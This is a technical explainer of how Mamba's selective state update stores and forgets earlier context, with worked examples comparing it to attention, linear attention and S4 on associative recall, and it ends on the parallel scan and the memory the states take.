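# Mamba's selective state update and its recall of earlier context

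## What a Mamba layer replaces, and what recall means

Mamba is a type of neural network for processing sequences, especially text. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. A Transformer keeps a record of everything it has read and rereads all of it at every step. A Mamba layer has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input, so old material has to fade to make room for new. Long inputs therefore take much less computation to process, but the layer can lose details. For example, if a model reads "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then a second "B", it should continue with "3" if it recalls the earlier pairing. A Transformer can look the pairing up, but a Mamba layer can produce the "3" only if it is still in the layer's memory.

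### Tokens, layers and channels

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short chunks, often whole words, from a fixed vocabulary. In "A 6 B 3 C 7", each letter and each digit counts as one token. The model turns each token into a list of D numbers, where D is the model's width. Each position in that list is a channel, so a model of width 512 has 512 channels at every token.

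These lists pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is its prediction of the next token. Training improves these predictions over a great deal of text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical layer into a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a state mixer, which transforms each position on its own. Only the sequence mixer can move the 3 from one position to another, so recall depends on it. In a Transformer, the sequence mixer is attention. Mamba replaces attention with a selective state space model and combines the two mixers into a single block.

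### Attention and the key-value cache

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer around one operation. At each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a key, a value and a query. The key works as a label on the token's entry, the value is the content of the entry, and the query is the label to search for. The layer compares the current query with every key so far by taking dot products, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

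$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the formula for the weights is the softmax. The condition $j \le t$ makes the attention causal, so the model can't use the next token to predict it. To enforce this condition, the layer sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before it applies the softmax.

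In the running example, the content to retrieve is the 3, but the label to search for is B, which belongs to the token before. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) describes the usual solution, a pair of attention operations in different layers called an induction head. The lower one copies into each token some information about its predecessor, so the entry for 3 now carries the mark "came after B". The upper one searches for that mark when B appears again. Suppose the search gives the 6, the 3 and the 7 scores of 1, 5 and 1 (invented numbers, with the letters left out). The softmax turns these into weights of about 2, 96 and 2 percent, so the output is very nearly the value of 3.

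In an attention layer, the first token is compared with one key, the second with two, and so on, so a text of n tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. A thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons and two thousand need about two million, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues considered this a good tradeoff for translating sentences. They estimated the computation at the order of $n^2 d$ for an attention layer and $n d^2$ for a conventional recurrent layer, where d is the width, so attention needs less computation as long as the text is shorter than the width. Their width was 512, and at that width attention needs far more computation than a recurrent layer for a text of a hundred thousand tokens.

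Memory grows too. A model that writes text one token at a time would waste a great deal of effort if it recomputed all the old keys and values at each step, so it stores them. This store is the key-value cache. For each token it holds one key and one value per layer and per key-value head (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works the sum for Llama-3-70B, a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, keys of length 128 and two bytes per number:

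$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

That comes to 42 gigabytes for a single text of 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for one of a million. Newer designs use less memory per token. DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, needs 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth as much. The cache still gains an entry with every token, and the model still has to read all the entries to process each new token.

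### Recurrence, and attention as a running sum

A recurrent layer has no such cache. It carries a state, a fixed-size array of numbers, and at each token it computes a new state from the old one and the current input: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The prefix, meaning all the tokens read so far, can affect the layer's later outputs only through $h_t$. Processing the millionth token therefore takes no more computation or memory than processing the tenth. But if the state has lost the 3, the layer cannot recover it unless the input supplies it again.

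Attention and recurrence look like different kinds of machine, and Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed how small a change turns one into the other. Leave out the exponential in the softmax. What token j contributes to the output is then its value times a plain dot product, $v_j (k_j^\top q_t)$, and matrix multiplication allows the brackets to move: $(v_j k_j^\top)\, q_t$. The part in brackets is a grid of numbers, each one an entry of the value multiplied by an entry of the key, and the query does not appear in it. So the layer can add up these grids as the tokens arrive and discard the individual keys and values:

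$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

This is linear attention. Its state $S_t$ has the same size after ten tokens as after ten million. The 2020 version also passes keys and queries through a function that keeps the scores positive, and divides the output by a running total so that the weights sum to one. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, note that later models omit the division. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced the idea of writing products of keys and values into a finite memory to networks of the early 1990s, which predate the Transformer.

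In the running example, suppose the pairs for A, B and C have the keys (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and each value is a single number. After three writes the state is (6, 3, 7). The query for B is (0,1,0), and its dot product with the state is 3, the correct value. A fourth pair, "D 4", needs a key that overlaps with at least one of the others, because three dimensions can't fit four keys all at right angles. If D's key is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (6, 5.4, 10.2), and the query for B returns 5.4 instead of 3.

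An attention layer with the same four keys would also give D's entry some weight, but it could reduce that weight to almost nothing by scaling up its scores before the softmax. Linear attention can't do this, because a longer query magnifies the right answer and the interference equally. In the earlier example, the softmax turned scores of 1, 5 and 1 into a weight of 96 percent for the 3, whereas dividing each score by their sum gives it 71 percent. Changing the function applied to the keys and queries can't make linear attention match the softmax exactly either, since, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, that would need vectors with infinitely many dimensions.

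### State space models with fixed coefficients

Plain linear attention only ever adds to its state. The state space models that led to Mamba let old content fade as well. The best known is S4, from Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. Each channel has a state of its own, a vector of N numbers (N is the state size), and updates it like this:

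$$h_t = \bar{A}\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C\, h_t$$

$\bar{A}$ sets how much of the old state carries over, $\bar{B}$ where in the state the new input goes, and $C$ what the layer reads out. (The notation is standard and slightly unlucky here: these letters are coefficients and have nothing to do with the A, B and C of the string.) Training chooses the coefficients, and from then on they are the same at every token, which is why such a model is called time-invariant. Substituting the first equation into itself over and over gives

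$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C\, \bar{A}^{\,t-j}\, \bar{B}\, x_j$$

The weight on an earlier input depends only on $t-j$, the distance back to it. The sum is therefore a convolution, one fixed pattern of weights that slides along the text, and a computer can calculate it efficiently for all positions at once. According to Gu and Dao, earlier state space models stayed time-invariant to keep this efficiency. Such models could also use inputs from far back in a sequence. S4 scored 88 percent on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,384 steps on which all earlier models had done no better than random guessing.

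Text causes trouble for a different reason, and filler words show it well. Compare two sentences:

- "The code is 3 so enter"
- "The code is 3 um you know so enter"

Both should continue with "3". At "enter", the 3 is two tokens back in the first sentence and five back in the second. If the coefficients put a heavy weight on the token two back, that weight falls on the 3 in the first sentence but on "know" in the second. Smooth fading does no better. If a fixed 80 percent of the state survives each step, the 3 retains 0.64 of its strength at the end of the first sentence but 0.33 at the end of the second, where "know" retains 0.64. With no fading, the 3 keeps its full strength, but so does every filler word, such as "um".

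An earlier part of the network can shrink "um" to almost nothing before it reaches the state. That deals with the clutter, but the 3 still fades at every filler token, and its distance still varies from one sentence to the next. Gu and Dao tested this on selective copying, a task that scatters the tokens to be remembered among irrelevant ones at random spacing. S4 alone got 18.3 percent right, S4 inside blocks with multiplicative gates got about 57 percent, and a layer that computes its coefficients from the current token got 97 percent without any such gates. This last layer is the selective layer at the core of Mamba. It can leave the state almost untouched at "um" and write strongly at "3".

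So fixed coefficients are a poor fit for language in particular. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* explains that constant updates work very well for audio, which compresses easily, while in language the amount of information varies a lot from one token to the next.

### Associative recall

The running example calls for associative recall, which means returning the value that followed a key earlier in the same input. Researchers have long used this task as a laboratory test of memory in neural networks. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a version in which the input is a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and the correct output is 2. They argued that the task needs two abilities that the state space models of the time lacked, remembering a token that comes after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. The model must match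 the key within the input because, as Okpekpe and Orvieto stress, the pairings change from one string to the next. B may go with 3 in one string and 9 in another, so a model cannot rely on pairings it memorised in training.

That version has a single query, always at the end, and a tiny vocabulary. Arora and colleagues noticed that several attention-free models passed it perfectly and still lagged behind attention at recalling things in real text. They attributed this to ordinary language needing many recalls in one pass, at irregular positions and over a large vocabulary, and proposed multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. At every position, the model must check whether the same token has occurred before and, if it has, output the token that came right after the earlier occurrence. In the running example, the input "A 6 B 3 C 7" might continue "B ? A ? C ?", with the answers 3, 6 and 7,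 so the layer has to retain every pair. Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, where earlier tests had fewer than 50. *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses their generator for its training strings, which range from 4 pairs in 64 tokens at the easy end to 64 pairs in 256 tokens at the hard end.

Recall is different from following the general sense of a text. A model whose state kept only the gist of "A 6 B 3 C 7" might retain the fact that letters alternate with digits. When B appears again, the model would correctly predict that a digit comes next. If the state also held the set of digits but not which letter each one followed, choosing at random among 6, 3 and 7 would be right a third of the time. Goomba Lab compares Transformers to databases and state space models to brains, and points out that people cannot recite a phone book after one reading either. The comparison is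 loose, but it helps explain why a model can write fluent, sensible text and still give the wrong phone number.

Average scores can hide differences in how well models recall a name, a figure or a line of code from earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues compared attention with several attention-free models that predate Mamba. They found that tokens completing a rare pairing that appeared earlier, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice", made up 6.4 percent of all tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the gap in prediction quality. The models differed very little on the remaining tokens.

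To recall the 3 when B appears again, a Mamba layer must first write the 3 into its state in a form that B can retrieve. The state must then retain it through C, 7 and perhaps ten thousand other tokens, each of which determines how much of the state decays and how much new information is added.

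## Computing one selective update

At every token, a Mamba layer decays its state and adds to it. One number, the step size Δ, sets the strength of both. This coupling comes from the equation Gu and Dao built the layer on, which describes a memory in continuous time rather than token by token.

### From a differential equation to a step

For a single channel, the starting point is

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

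Here x is the channel's input, a single number, and h is the channel's state, which has N numbers. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so the N entries of the state don't affect one another. We can therefore follow just one entry, with a decay rate a and a write coefficient b. If a is negative, the entry decays at a rate proportional to its size while the input adds to it.

Tokens arrive one by one, so the layer needs a rule that jumps from one to the next. The usual rule, the zero-order hold, treats the input as constant for a stretch of time Δ and solves the equation exactly over that stretch. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post by the developers of Mamba's latest version, derives the rule with an integrating factor. For one entry the derivation is short. Multiply both sides of $h' = ah + bx$ by $e^{-a\tau}$ and collect the terms in h:

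$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\left(e^{-a\tau}h(\tau)\right) = e^{-a\tau}\, b\, x$$

Integrate from 0 to Δ, then multiply through by $e^{a\Delta}$:

$$h(\Delta) = e^{a\Delta}\,h(0) + \frac{e^{a\Delta}-1}{a}\; b\,x$$

The first term is the old state after it has faded, and the second is the new content. Δ appears in both. Gu and Dao suggest reading it as the time the system spends on the current input, although it isn't measured in seconds because text has no physical timing. When Δ is large, the old state fades and the new input builds up, while a very small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged.

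### What the layer computes from each token

Of the coefficients that S4 holds fixed after training, Mamba keeps only A fixed. It computes Δ, B and C afresh from the current token's vector $x_t$, which has one number for each of the D channels:

$$B_t = W_B\,x_t, \qquad C_t = W_C\,x_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \text{softplus}(W_\Delta\,x_t + \beta)$$

The W's are learned matrices and β is a learned bias. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, turns any number into a positive one. It is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, so a projection of 3 gives a Δ of about 3.05 and a projection of −4.6 gives about 0.01.

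| Quantity | Role | Where it comes from | Size at one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | decay rates | learned, same for every token | D × N |
| Δ | selection gate | projection of the token, then softplus | D |
| B | write vector | projection of the token | N |
| C | read vector | projection of the token | N |
| h | state | the previous state and the current token | D × N |

For channel d and state entry n, the update that Mamba's released code performs is

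$$h_t[d,n] = e^{\Delta_t[d]\,A[d,n]}\;h_{t-1}[d,n] + \Delta_t[d]\,B_t[n]\,x_t[d]$$

$$y_t[d] = \sum_n C_t[n]\,h_t[d,n]$$

Apart from the decay factor and the Δ in the write, this computation is linear attention. The token's D channel inputs serve as the value, $B_t$ as the key, and $C_t$ as the query, and the state is the same kind of grid of products.

All D channels share one write vector and one read vector, so every channel writes a token into its state along the same direction. Each channel has its own gate and decay rates, so one channel can retain a token that another discards. Every gate depends on the token's whole vector, so each channel's update also depends on the token's values in the other channels.

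Danielle and Paulo go through the implementation in *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, using the sizes from Mamba 2.8B. The model has 5,120 channels at this point in the network and 16 state entries per channel, so each layer's state holds 81,920 numbers. The code also adds a learned multiple of the current input to each channel's output. This shortcut bypasses the state, so it doesn't affect recall.

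The code trains a matrix called A_log and computes $A = -\exp(A_{log})$ from it, so A is always negative. Since Δ is always positive, the decay factor falls between 0 and 1. Each update can therefore shrink old content in the state but can't amplify it, so old entries can't grow without bound over a long text.

Gu and Dao kept A fixed, although everything around it depends on the token. They reasoned that A acts only through the product ΔA, so a Δ that varies from token to token already makes the decay vary. They guessed that a token-dependent A would perform about the same. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) later tried one in *Mamba-3* and found that it did.

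Gu and Dao first designed the gate's projection to produce a single number, copied to all D channels, because they reasoned that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. They then let the projection produce R numbers, which a second matrix maps to the D channels. In a language model of about 360 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 9.12 with a fixed Δ, 8.97 with one number, and 8.71 with 64. Letting channels weight tokens differently therefore seems to help, though modestly.

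### The factor that the code leaves out

The code uses $\Delta B x$, while the exact rule has $(e^{\Delta A}-1)/A$ in place of $\Delta$. The approximation $e^z \approx 1+z$ reduces this exact factor to $\Delta$. Gu and Dao's paper gives the exact rule, so anyone who works from the paper alone will compute slightly different states from those of the released models. *Mamba-3 Part 2* says the implementation "frankensteined" two methods together.

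The code uses the gate Δ itself as the input factor, which is a good approximation while ΔA is small. With A = −1, the exact factor is 0.00995 at Δ = 0.01, 0.63 at Δ = 1, and 0.95 at Δ = 3. The exact factor never exceeds 1/|A|, but the code's factor grows without limit. A token with a very large gate clears the old state in both versions, but the code also gives that token's input a large weight.

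This simplification probably matters little for a trained model, since training can shrink B to compensate. According to *MambaByte* (2024), a version of Mamba that reads raw bytes instead of tokens, it made no significant difference to performance, and A was the coefficient that needed care. The simplification had no derivation of its own for a long time, until Lahoti and colleagues supplied one and named the rule exponential-Euler. The rule solves the decay exactly and approximates only the input's contribution, with an error that shrinks as the square of Δ.

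### The special case with one gate

With one state entry per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes something much older. Gu and Dao state this as a theorem, and the proof needs only the definition of softplus. Let $z_t$ be the linear function of the token that goes into the softplus, bias included. Then

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = e^{-\ln(1+e^{z_t})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_t}} = 1-\sigma(z_t)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. That is the decay factor. With A = −1, the exact write factor is $1-e^{-\Delta_t}$, which equals $\sigma(z_t)$. Write $g_t$ for $\sigma(z_t)$, and the exact rule reads

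$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

This is the gate of classical recurrent networks. Designs such as the quasi-recurrent network and the simple recurrent unit used gates of this sort years before Mamba, but with one number of state per channel and no token-dependent B or C. (The theorem holds for the exact rule. In the code's version the write factor is $-\ln(1-g_t)$, which is nearly the same for a small gate but comes to 3.0 when g is 0.95.)

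Suppose the state holds 3, from "B 3", and the next input is 7, from "C 7". A gate of 0.01 gives 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 7 = 3.04, so the 3 survives and the 7 barely changes the state. A gate of 0.9 gives 6.6, which is mostly 7. A gate of 0.5 gives 5, a digit that never appeared in the text. No setting of this gate records the 7 and also keeps the 3, because raising g to add more of the new number also removes more of the old one.

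As Δ goes to 0, the decay factor goes to 1 and the write goes to 0, so the layer keeps its state and ignores the token. *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a related architecture, describes this as freezing time. A real gate only approaches this limit because softplus is never exactly zero. A Δ of 0.001 needs a projection of about −6.9, and 0.0001 needs about −9.2. A large Δ erases the state and replaces it with the current token. Gu and Dao point out that this is useful at the boundary between two unrelated documents, where nothing from the first should carry over into the second.

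The full layer has more freedom than the special case. B can write the 7 to a different entry from the 3. A B near zero allows forgetting without writing, and a large B with a small Δ allows a strong write with little forgetting. But B does not affect the decay, and Δ acts on all N entries of a channel at once. When the layer opens the gate to store "C 7", the entry that holds the digit paired with the letter B also fades, even if nothing new is written there. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) built a variant in which the gate varies across state entries instead of channels, so it can erase one entry and keep the others. On a recall task in which newer pairings replace older ones, it matched or beat the ordinary layer at every size they tried.

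### The other gate in the block

Mamba has a second multiplicative factor, and people call it a gate too. Before the update, the block splits into two branches. One passes through the short convolution, a filter over the last few tokens, and then through the selective update. The other applies a linear projection and a smooth nonlinearity to the same token and produces a vector $z_t$ (unrelated to the z above), which multiplies the output of the first branch channel by channel:

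$$\text{output}_t = W_{out}\,(y_t \odot z_t)$$

When the second "B" arrives, the output gate can block a channel or let it through, but it doesn't change the state. It can't bring back the 3 if that faded from the state a thousand tokens ago, and the content of a channel it blocks now is still there for the next token.

Gu and Dao preferred to call what Δ does "selection" because "gating" had come to mean almost any multiplication inside a network. Gating originally meant controlling what passes along the sequence, and only the selection gate does this.

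The output gate can help with recall. Huang and colleagues proved that a Mamba block with fixed, S4-style coefficients can solve MQAR exactly. The recurrence stores every key's value in its own group of channels, and the output gate selects the right group when the query comes. The number of channels must therefore grow with the number of keys multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### How much of an earlier token survives

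Substituting the update into itself gives the output as a weighted sum over all the tokens so far, just as it did for S4. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, used this form to compare Mamba with attention. In one channel, the weight of token s in the output at token t is

$$w_{t,s} = \sum_{n} C_t[n]\;\exp\!\Big(A_n\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Big)\;\Delta_s\,B_s[n]$$

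The exponential is the retention, the fraction of an item stored at token s that remains at token t. It is the product of all the decay factors after s, and because each factor is an exponential, their gates add in the exponent. The sum excludes token s's own gate because that gate controls how strongly s was written into the state.

Retention in the selective layer depends on the total of Δ over the steps between s and t, rather than on the number of steps as in S4. Ten thousand tokens with Δ near zero may erase less of a stored item than one token with Δ = 3, which on its own leaves 5 percent when A = −1. This is how the selective layer handles the "um you know" in the earlier example. However, a single token wrongly given a large Δ can erase most of an item. After a thousand tokens with Δ = 0.001, 37 percent of the item is left, and one more token with Δ = 3 reduces that to 2 percent.

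Ali and colleagues note that every state entry of every channel has its own pattern of weights, whereas a Transformer has one per attention head. Mamba 2.8B therefore has 81,920 patterns per layer. These patterns are far from independent, because all the channels share B and C and differ only in their gates and decay rates.

A bigger difference from attention is when the layer computes the factors in $w_{t,s}$. The query determines only $C_t$ and the last gate in the sum, $\Delta_t$, which fades everything already stored in an entry by the same factor. The strength and address of the write were fixed when the layer read s, and the rest of the decay was fixed as it read the tokens in between. All of this happened before the second "B" arrived, whereas an attention layer can do the whole comparison after it arrives.

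The running example is small enough to work by hand. Take one channel with three state entries, all with A = −1, and suppose that the short convolution lets the layer file each digit under its letter. The write vectors are then (1,0,0) for A's digit, (0,1,0) for B's and (0,0,1) for C's. Let the gate be 0.1 at each digit and practically zero at each letter. The decay factor at a digit is $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.905, and by the code's rule each digit goes in at a tenth of its size:

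| After reading | Entry for A | Entry for B | Entry for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C 7 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

When "B" appears again, a read vector of (0,10,0) picks out the middle entry and undoes the factor of a tenth. The result is 2.7 instead of 3 because storing "C 7" reduced B's stored value by 10%.

Adding 100 filler tokens before the second "B", each with a gate of 0.01, multiplies the retention by a further $e^{-1}$, because their gates sum to 1. The same read then returns 1.0. With filler gates of 0.001 it would return 2.5, and with gates of 0.05 about 0.02.

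All three entries shrink together, so a later layer could in principle scale them back up. But filler also adds its own contribution to the state. In the special case $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, the weights always add up to one, so the filler gains whatever share the stored value loses. The last column below gives the typical size of the filler's total contribution if each filler input is +1 or −1 at random, so that much of it cancels.

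| Gate g at each filler token | Stored value left after 100 tokens | Combined weight of the filler | Typical filler noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 63% | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |

A stored value of 1 would still stand out in the middle row, at 0.37 against noise of about 0.07. In the top row it would be 0.006 against noise of 0.16, and scaling up cannot separate the two. In the full layer, B can direct filler away from the entry that matters, and a weak remnant then stays readable for longer.

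These figures assume A = −1. The entries of a channel normally have different decay rates, and the fast ones forget much sooner. With Δ = 0.01 over the same 100 tokens:

| A | Retention |
|---|---|
| −1 | 37% |
| −2 | 14% |
| −3 | 5% |
| −4 | 2% |

Gu and Dao start training with A at −1, −2, −3 and so on, down to −16 when a channel has 16 entries. They set the bias so that each channel's Δ starts between 0.001 and 0.1. In a new model, a channel's slowest-decaying entry therefore falls to 37 percent of its value after 10 to 1,000 tokens, and the fastest does so 16 times sooner. Training can change all these values, and their exact starting point seems not to matter much. Random initial decay rates gave the same perplexity as this scheme, 8.71, and starting every entry of A at −1/2 gave 8.85.

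For an entry with A = −1 to keep 37 percent of the 3 across ten thousand tokens, the gates in between must average 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest gate value at the start of training.

Huang and colleagues give a general condition under which an early token permanently keeps some influence on the state. The sum of the later gates must stay below a fixed limit, however long the text grows. Otherwise the token's influence shrinks to zero, and it shrinks exponentially if the gate settles at even a small positive value. Whether trained models keep their gates that low is easy to measure because, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) notes, the gate is the direct output of a projection and anyone with the model can record it.

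### The original evidence for selection

Gu and Dao argued for token-dependent coefficients partly using results from two synthetic tasks. These 2023 results are best read as evidence that the mechanism works on tasks that suit it.

For selective copying, each sequence had 4,096 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 16, including one noise token. The model had to reproduce 16 data tokens. All the models had two layers and a width of 64.

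| Block design | Accuracy with S4 | Accuracy with the selective layer |
|---|---|---|
| No output gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

H3, an earlier design by Fu and colleagues, places a state space layer between two multiplicative gates. In the table, S4 with multiplicative gates scores about 40 points lower than the selective layer without them. Adding the gates to the selective layer raises its score by less than three points.

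The noise in this task has its own symbol, so the token alone gives the layer enough information to keep the gate shut. Huang and colleagues tested a task without such a marker, in which the model reads 50 random tokens and must return the fifth. Only its position distinguishes the fifth token, and a bare selective layer, with no convolution or output gate, scored 8 percent. When they added the position to each token's vector, the layer scored 100 percent, with decay factors mostly near 0 before the fifth token and near 1 from that token on. An S4-style layer stayed at 8 percent even with the positions. The selection gate can therefore work as the algebra predicts, provided that its input vector contains the information needed to set it. In a deep model, lower layers can supply some of that information.

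Mamba no longer stands out for skipping obvious noise. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) compared newer recurrent designs on sequences with stretches of noise inserted, and Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 ranked in the middle. According to the paper, letting channels mix during the state update helps, but Mamba's diagonal A prevents this.

On real text, Gu and Dao tested the selective parts one at a time in models of about 350 million parameters. With fixed coefficients throughout, perplexity was 10.93. Making only B depend on the token lowered it to 10.15, only C to 9.98, only Δ to 9.81, and all three together to 8.71. Δ is the most important of the three, as they say, but by a fairly narrow margin over C. The separate gains add up to 2.85, more than the joint gain of 2.22, so their claim that the three "synergize" is overstated. The clearer interaction is with the size of the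 state. Raising N from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when B and C depended on the token, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they were fixed, because extra entries are of little use if every token has to be written to them in the same proportions.

Gu and Dao used the induction task, a small test of associative recall, to train two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and test them on lengths up to 1,048,576. Mamba, with 74,000 parameters, had perfect accuracy at every length tested. No other model stayed accurate beyond 512 tokens. The best attention model scored 99.6 percent at 512 tokens, 67.6 percent at 1,024 and 7.0 percent at 4,096.

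The attention models failed on sequences longer than any they had trained on, and even the position scheme designed for such sequences helped only a little. The models still had every token in their caches, so their failure doesn't show that Mamba has the better memory.

The task is also about as easy for a selective layer as a recall task can be. The model has to remember one token from a vocabulary of 16, so the state has to carry only four bits, and everything else is filler. The model only needs to open the gate for the token after the key, then hold it as near to zero as possible until the key returns. Since almost nothing else enters the state, even a faint trace of the token meets little interference, and a policy that works for 256 tokens can work for a million. Huang and colleagues describe the task as a simple version of the induction task. In the full version, the model must report,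 for every token, what followed that token's most recent appearance, so any token may turn out to be a key and new answers have to replace old ones.

"A 6 B 3 C 7" is harder because any of the three letters may appear again, so the layer has to store every pair, and each new pair weakens the earlier ones. With a gate of 0.1 per pair and A = −1, the first of 64 pairs would be down to 0.2 percent of its original strength by the time the last one was stored, even with no filler tokens in the text. A trained layer can reduce this loss with smaller gates and larger write vectors, but then all 64 pairs have to share the same N entries in each channel.

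## Running the update over a whole sequence

A Mamba model runs the selective update in thousands of channels and dozens of layers. When the model generates text, it runs the update one token at a time. During training, the whole text is available from the start, and processing it token by token would leave most of a GPU's parallel processors idle. The practical limit on state size therefore depends on how well the update runs in parallel.

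### Through one block

Take the 3 in "A 6 B 3 C 7" as it enters a block of Mamba 2.8B. It arrives as a vector u of 2,560 numbers, the model's width, and passes through five stages:

1. Two input projections each turn u into 5,120 numbers. One result, x, goes on to the recurrence. The other passes through a smooth nonlinearity and becomes the output gate z.
2. The short convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that channel's last four values, and the same nonlinearity follows.
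3. The selective update computes Δ, B and C from the convolved vector, updates 16 state entries in each channel, and reads out one number per channel.
4. The output gate multiplies these 5,120 numbers by z, channel by channel.
5. The output projection turns the product back into 2,560 numbers, and the block adds them to u.

Information moves between tokens only in stages 2 and 3. The convolution reaches back three tokens, so at the token "3" the convolved vector also contains a trace of the token "B", and the write vector can depend on both. Information from further back has to come through the state.

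Gu and Dao doubled the width inside the block to enlarge the state. The block's three large matrices hold $6d^2$ parameters for a model of width d, about 39 million here. A Transformer layer, which combines attention and a feed-forward network, holds about $12d^2$, so a Mamba model has nearly twice as many layers as a Transformer of the same size.

### Why S4's shortcut fails

S4's output is a convolution, with one list of weights k for every position, so training can skip the states altogether:

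$$y_2 = k_0x_2 + k_1x_1, \qquad y_3 = k_0x_3 + k_1x_2 + k_2x_1$$

The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for such sliding sums, computes all T outputs with work on the order of $T\log T$.

In a selective layer, the weight of $x_1$ in $y_2$ contains the decay at token 2, while the weight of $x_2$ in $y_3$ contains the decay at token 3. Each token has its own gate, so no single $k_1$ fits both weights. For 4,096 tokens, S4 needs 4,096 weights per channel and the selective layer has about 8.4 million, so the selective layer has to go back to the recurrence.

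Running the recurrence over a whole sequence is difficult because each state depends on the one before it and the states take up a lot of memory. The amount of arithmetic is not the obstacle. According to Gu and Dao, the recurrence takes on the order of $TN$ operations per channel, against $T\log T$ for the convolution, but it has the smaller constant factor. With $N = 16$ and a very long text, the recurrence can need fewer operations than the convolution.

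### The parallel scan

For one state entry, write the update as $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $a_t$ is the decay factor and $b_t$ is everything the token adds. A token is then just a pair of numbers. Applying token 1 and then token 2 to a state h gives

$$a_2(a_1h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2a_1)\,h + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

This has the same form as a single update, so two tokens combine into one pair:

$$(a_1, b_1) \text{ then } (a_2, b_2) \;=\; (a_2a_1,\; a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

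The order of the tokens matters, but the grouping doesn't. A GPU can combine tokens 3 and 4 before it knows the state that tokens 1 and 2 leave behind. Take four tokens with invented numbers, starting from an empty state:

| Token | Pair (a, b) | State, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0.8, 1) | 2.2 |

In the first round of the scan, one processor combines tokens 1 and 2 into (0.9, 3) while another combines tokens 3 and 4 into (0.4, 1). In the second round, one processor combines these two pairs into (0.36, 2.2), where 2.2 is the correct final state. Another meanwhile combines (0.9, 3) with token 3 alone to get (0.45, 1.5), which gives the missing state at token 3, 1.5. The first number in each combined pair is the retention across its tokens. For tokens 3 and 4 it is 0.4, so the 3 that token 1 wrote contributes 1.2 to the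 final 2.2.

Doubling the length of the text adds one round, so 1,024 tokens take 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. This simple version repeats some work. Gu and Dao use a version that keeps the total work proportional to the length of the text but takes about twice as many rounds.

The scan needs all the pairs in advance. A Mamba layer can prepare them all at once because its gates don't depend on its previous state. The scan doesn't apply to older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, whose gates do depend on the previous state.

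### Keeping the states out of main memory

With the scan, the states don't have to be computed one after another, but storing them all would still take a lot of memory. The state of one Mamba 2.8B layer is 16 times as large as the layer's input or output at one token. For a text of 2,048 tokens, at two bytes per number, the states would take 336 MB per layer, while the outputs take 21 MB.

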